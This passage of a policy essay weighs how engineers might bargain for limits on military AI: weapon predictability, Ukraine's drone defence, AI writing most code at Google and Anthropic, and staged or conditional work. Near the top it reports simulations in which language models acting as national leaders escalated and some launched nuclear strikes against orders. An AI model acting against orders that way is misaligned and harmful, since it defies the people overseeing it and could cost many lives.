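Good engineering may also be unable to make autonomous weapons predictable. According to the institute's post, an army wants to know how its own weapon will behave, but an enemy who can also predict this will exploit it. With language models, another concern is escalation. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which all five models playing national leaders tended to escalate. In later tests with 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. All of these models are now old and the wars were imaginary, so the tests are a reason to check current models but don't show how those models behave.

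The effect of refusing depends mostly on what armies do with weapons that fail their tests. Losing good engineers delays an unreliable weapon if officials hold it back, but may get more people killed if they use it anyway. The Pentagon's test results and waivers would help show which is more likely, but the public sees few of them.

### Defenders who cannot wait

Ukraine is the hardest case for engineers who want limits before they will work. In 2023 its commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, described loitering munitions and defences against them, such as jamming, as critical to the war. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, he singled out Russia's Lancet, which tracks targets using a chip made by the American company Nvidia, as especially difficult to stop. If an engineer withholds a better defence until limits are negotiated, people may die who could have been protected.

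The length of the wait depends on the kind of limit the engineer demands. A published contract term can take far less time to agree than an American statute. Making Ukraine wait for the statute would be unreasonable when a contract term would protect against the same misuse. Companies could also prepare standard terms before a war starts, or supply interceptors immediately while they negotiate over weapons that attack people.

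Some limits would still hinder commanders. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. If the operator has already chosen a tank, software can steer the drone for the last kilometre, and a person has still judged the attack. But if the drone loses its link before the operator chooses a target, and then searches for soldiers by itself, it attacks without a person's judgement. Ukrainian commanders might say they need both kinds of drone.

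Zaluzhnyi's statement shows that drones and jamming matter, but not that Ukraine needs drones to choose their own human targets. Combat records could show how many successful attacks required drones to do this and how often those drones hit the wrong people. If much of Ukraine's defence depended on such drones, engineers would have a good reason to accept a narrow exception that expired when the war ended.

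### When AI writes most of the code

Engineers have less leverage if their employer can give their work to an AI system. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, although engineers still approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added in May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

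By September 2026, Claude was writing over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase. The company's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's Chinese summary of its share-sale filing, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Three months earlier, the multiple had been eight. Anthropic warned then that counting lines of code overstates productivity gains, but even a much smaller gain would change how many engineers a company needs.

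AI affects a refusing engineer's leverage in two opposite ways. It makes engineers easier to replace, because a colleague with a team of AI agents can take over a refuser's work. But if ten engineers now do what a hundred used to do, each directs ten times as much work, and losing one could disrupt a project more. Which effect is larger depends on whether the engineer was mainly writing code or deciding what to build.

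Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people still made most of the planning decisions in about 400,000 coding sessions studied between October 2025 and April 2026, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. An expert who refuses to work therefore withholds their planning and the extra work Claude would do under their direction, as well as their own labor.

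That advantage is shrinking. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favoured the models because it used only moments when people had chosen badly, but their results still improved within five months. In November Anthropic said that a drastic acceleration in AI progress was imminent, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

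The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan in May said automation was reducing the number of employees across the industry and making a protest like the one over Maven harder to organise. The person who wrote the threshold pledge thought AI companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that the time when a walkout could have a major impact might be ending.

Engineers at companies that sell general-purpose models may have no targeting project to refuse, because under an any-lawful-use contract, soldiers and contractors can ask the model to write targeting software for them. Before the company delivers the model, these engineers would need to get a limit on what customers may build with it.

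AI has probably reduced the leverage of large groups of ordinary engineers more than that of small groups of senior ones. People who choose research directions are still hard to replace. So are engineers with security clearances, because someone has to install classified systems and work with the officers who use them. If a company lost several such people and still released its next model on time, that would be strong evidence that even they had lost their leverage. If AI keeps improving at its current pace, those who plan to use this leverage have reason to use it soon.

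### Between refusing everything and signing up

Refusing all military work is a poor way to bargain for limits, because the army loses the engineer's labor whether or not it accepts them. An engineer who would return once the limits were in force gives the army a reason to accept them. Total refusal still makes sense for a pacifist, or for someone who believes that no buyer would keep its word.

Engineers can also choose something in between:

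| Choice | What the buyer gets now | What the engineer can still withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged work | Early versions and tests | The parts needed for real operations | The buyer may finish the system alone |
| Defensive projects only | Interceptors, for example | All other military work | The buyer may adapt the technology for attacks |
| Work that stops if a limit is dropped | The full system | Updates and support | The engineer may not find out, or may find out too late |

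Engineers could model staged work on the commitments described in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which concerns the dangers of advanced AI in general. A company promises to have a matching protection in place if its model gains a certain dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People can agree to this even if they disagree about how soon the danger will arrive.

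A military version might let engineers build targeting software for a test range immediately. To use it in combat, the army would first have to sign a published rule on human judgement and accept an independent auditor. The engineers would keep some of their early leverage by withholding an essential part until then. But that part has to be difficult to make. If it only connects the software to the army's radio network, a contractor with a coding model could probably write it in an afternoon.

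Defensive work needs a precise definition, because a shield against nuclear missiles could also help a country strike first. So engineers could agree to build interceptors against short-range missiles and drones but refuse to let the buyer use the same software to find people. Whether this works depends on how often armies reuse defensive software in other weapons, which an auditor could check by comparing the code.

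The engineers' promise to stop work if a limit is dropped suits urgent projects, since the buyer gets its system at once. But the engineers give up most of their early leverage, and in the illustration they would need 31 refusals instead of 7. Their contract would also have to require the company to tell them about any change to the limits and let them move to other work without losing their jobs.

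This promise is most useful when the supplier runs the model itself or the buyer needs frequent updates. If the company has handed over the weights for use on an air-gapped network, the engineers can withhold only the next version, so they should insist that the limits be in force before delivery.
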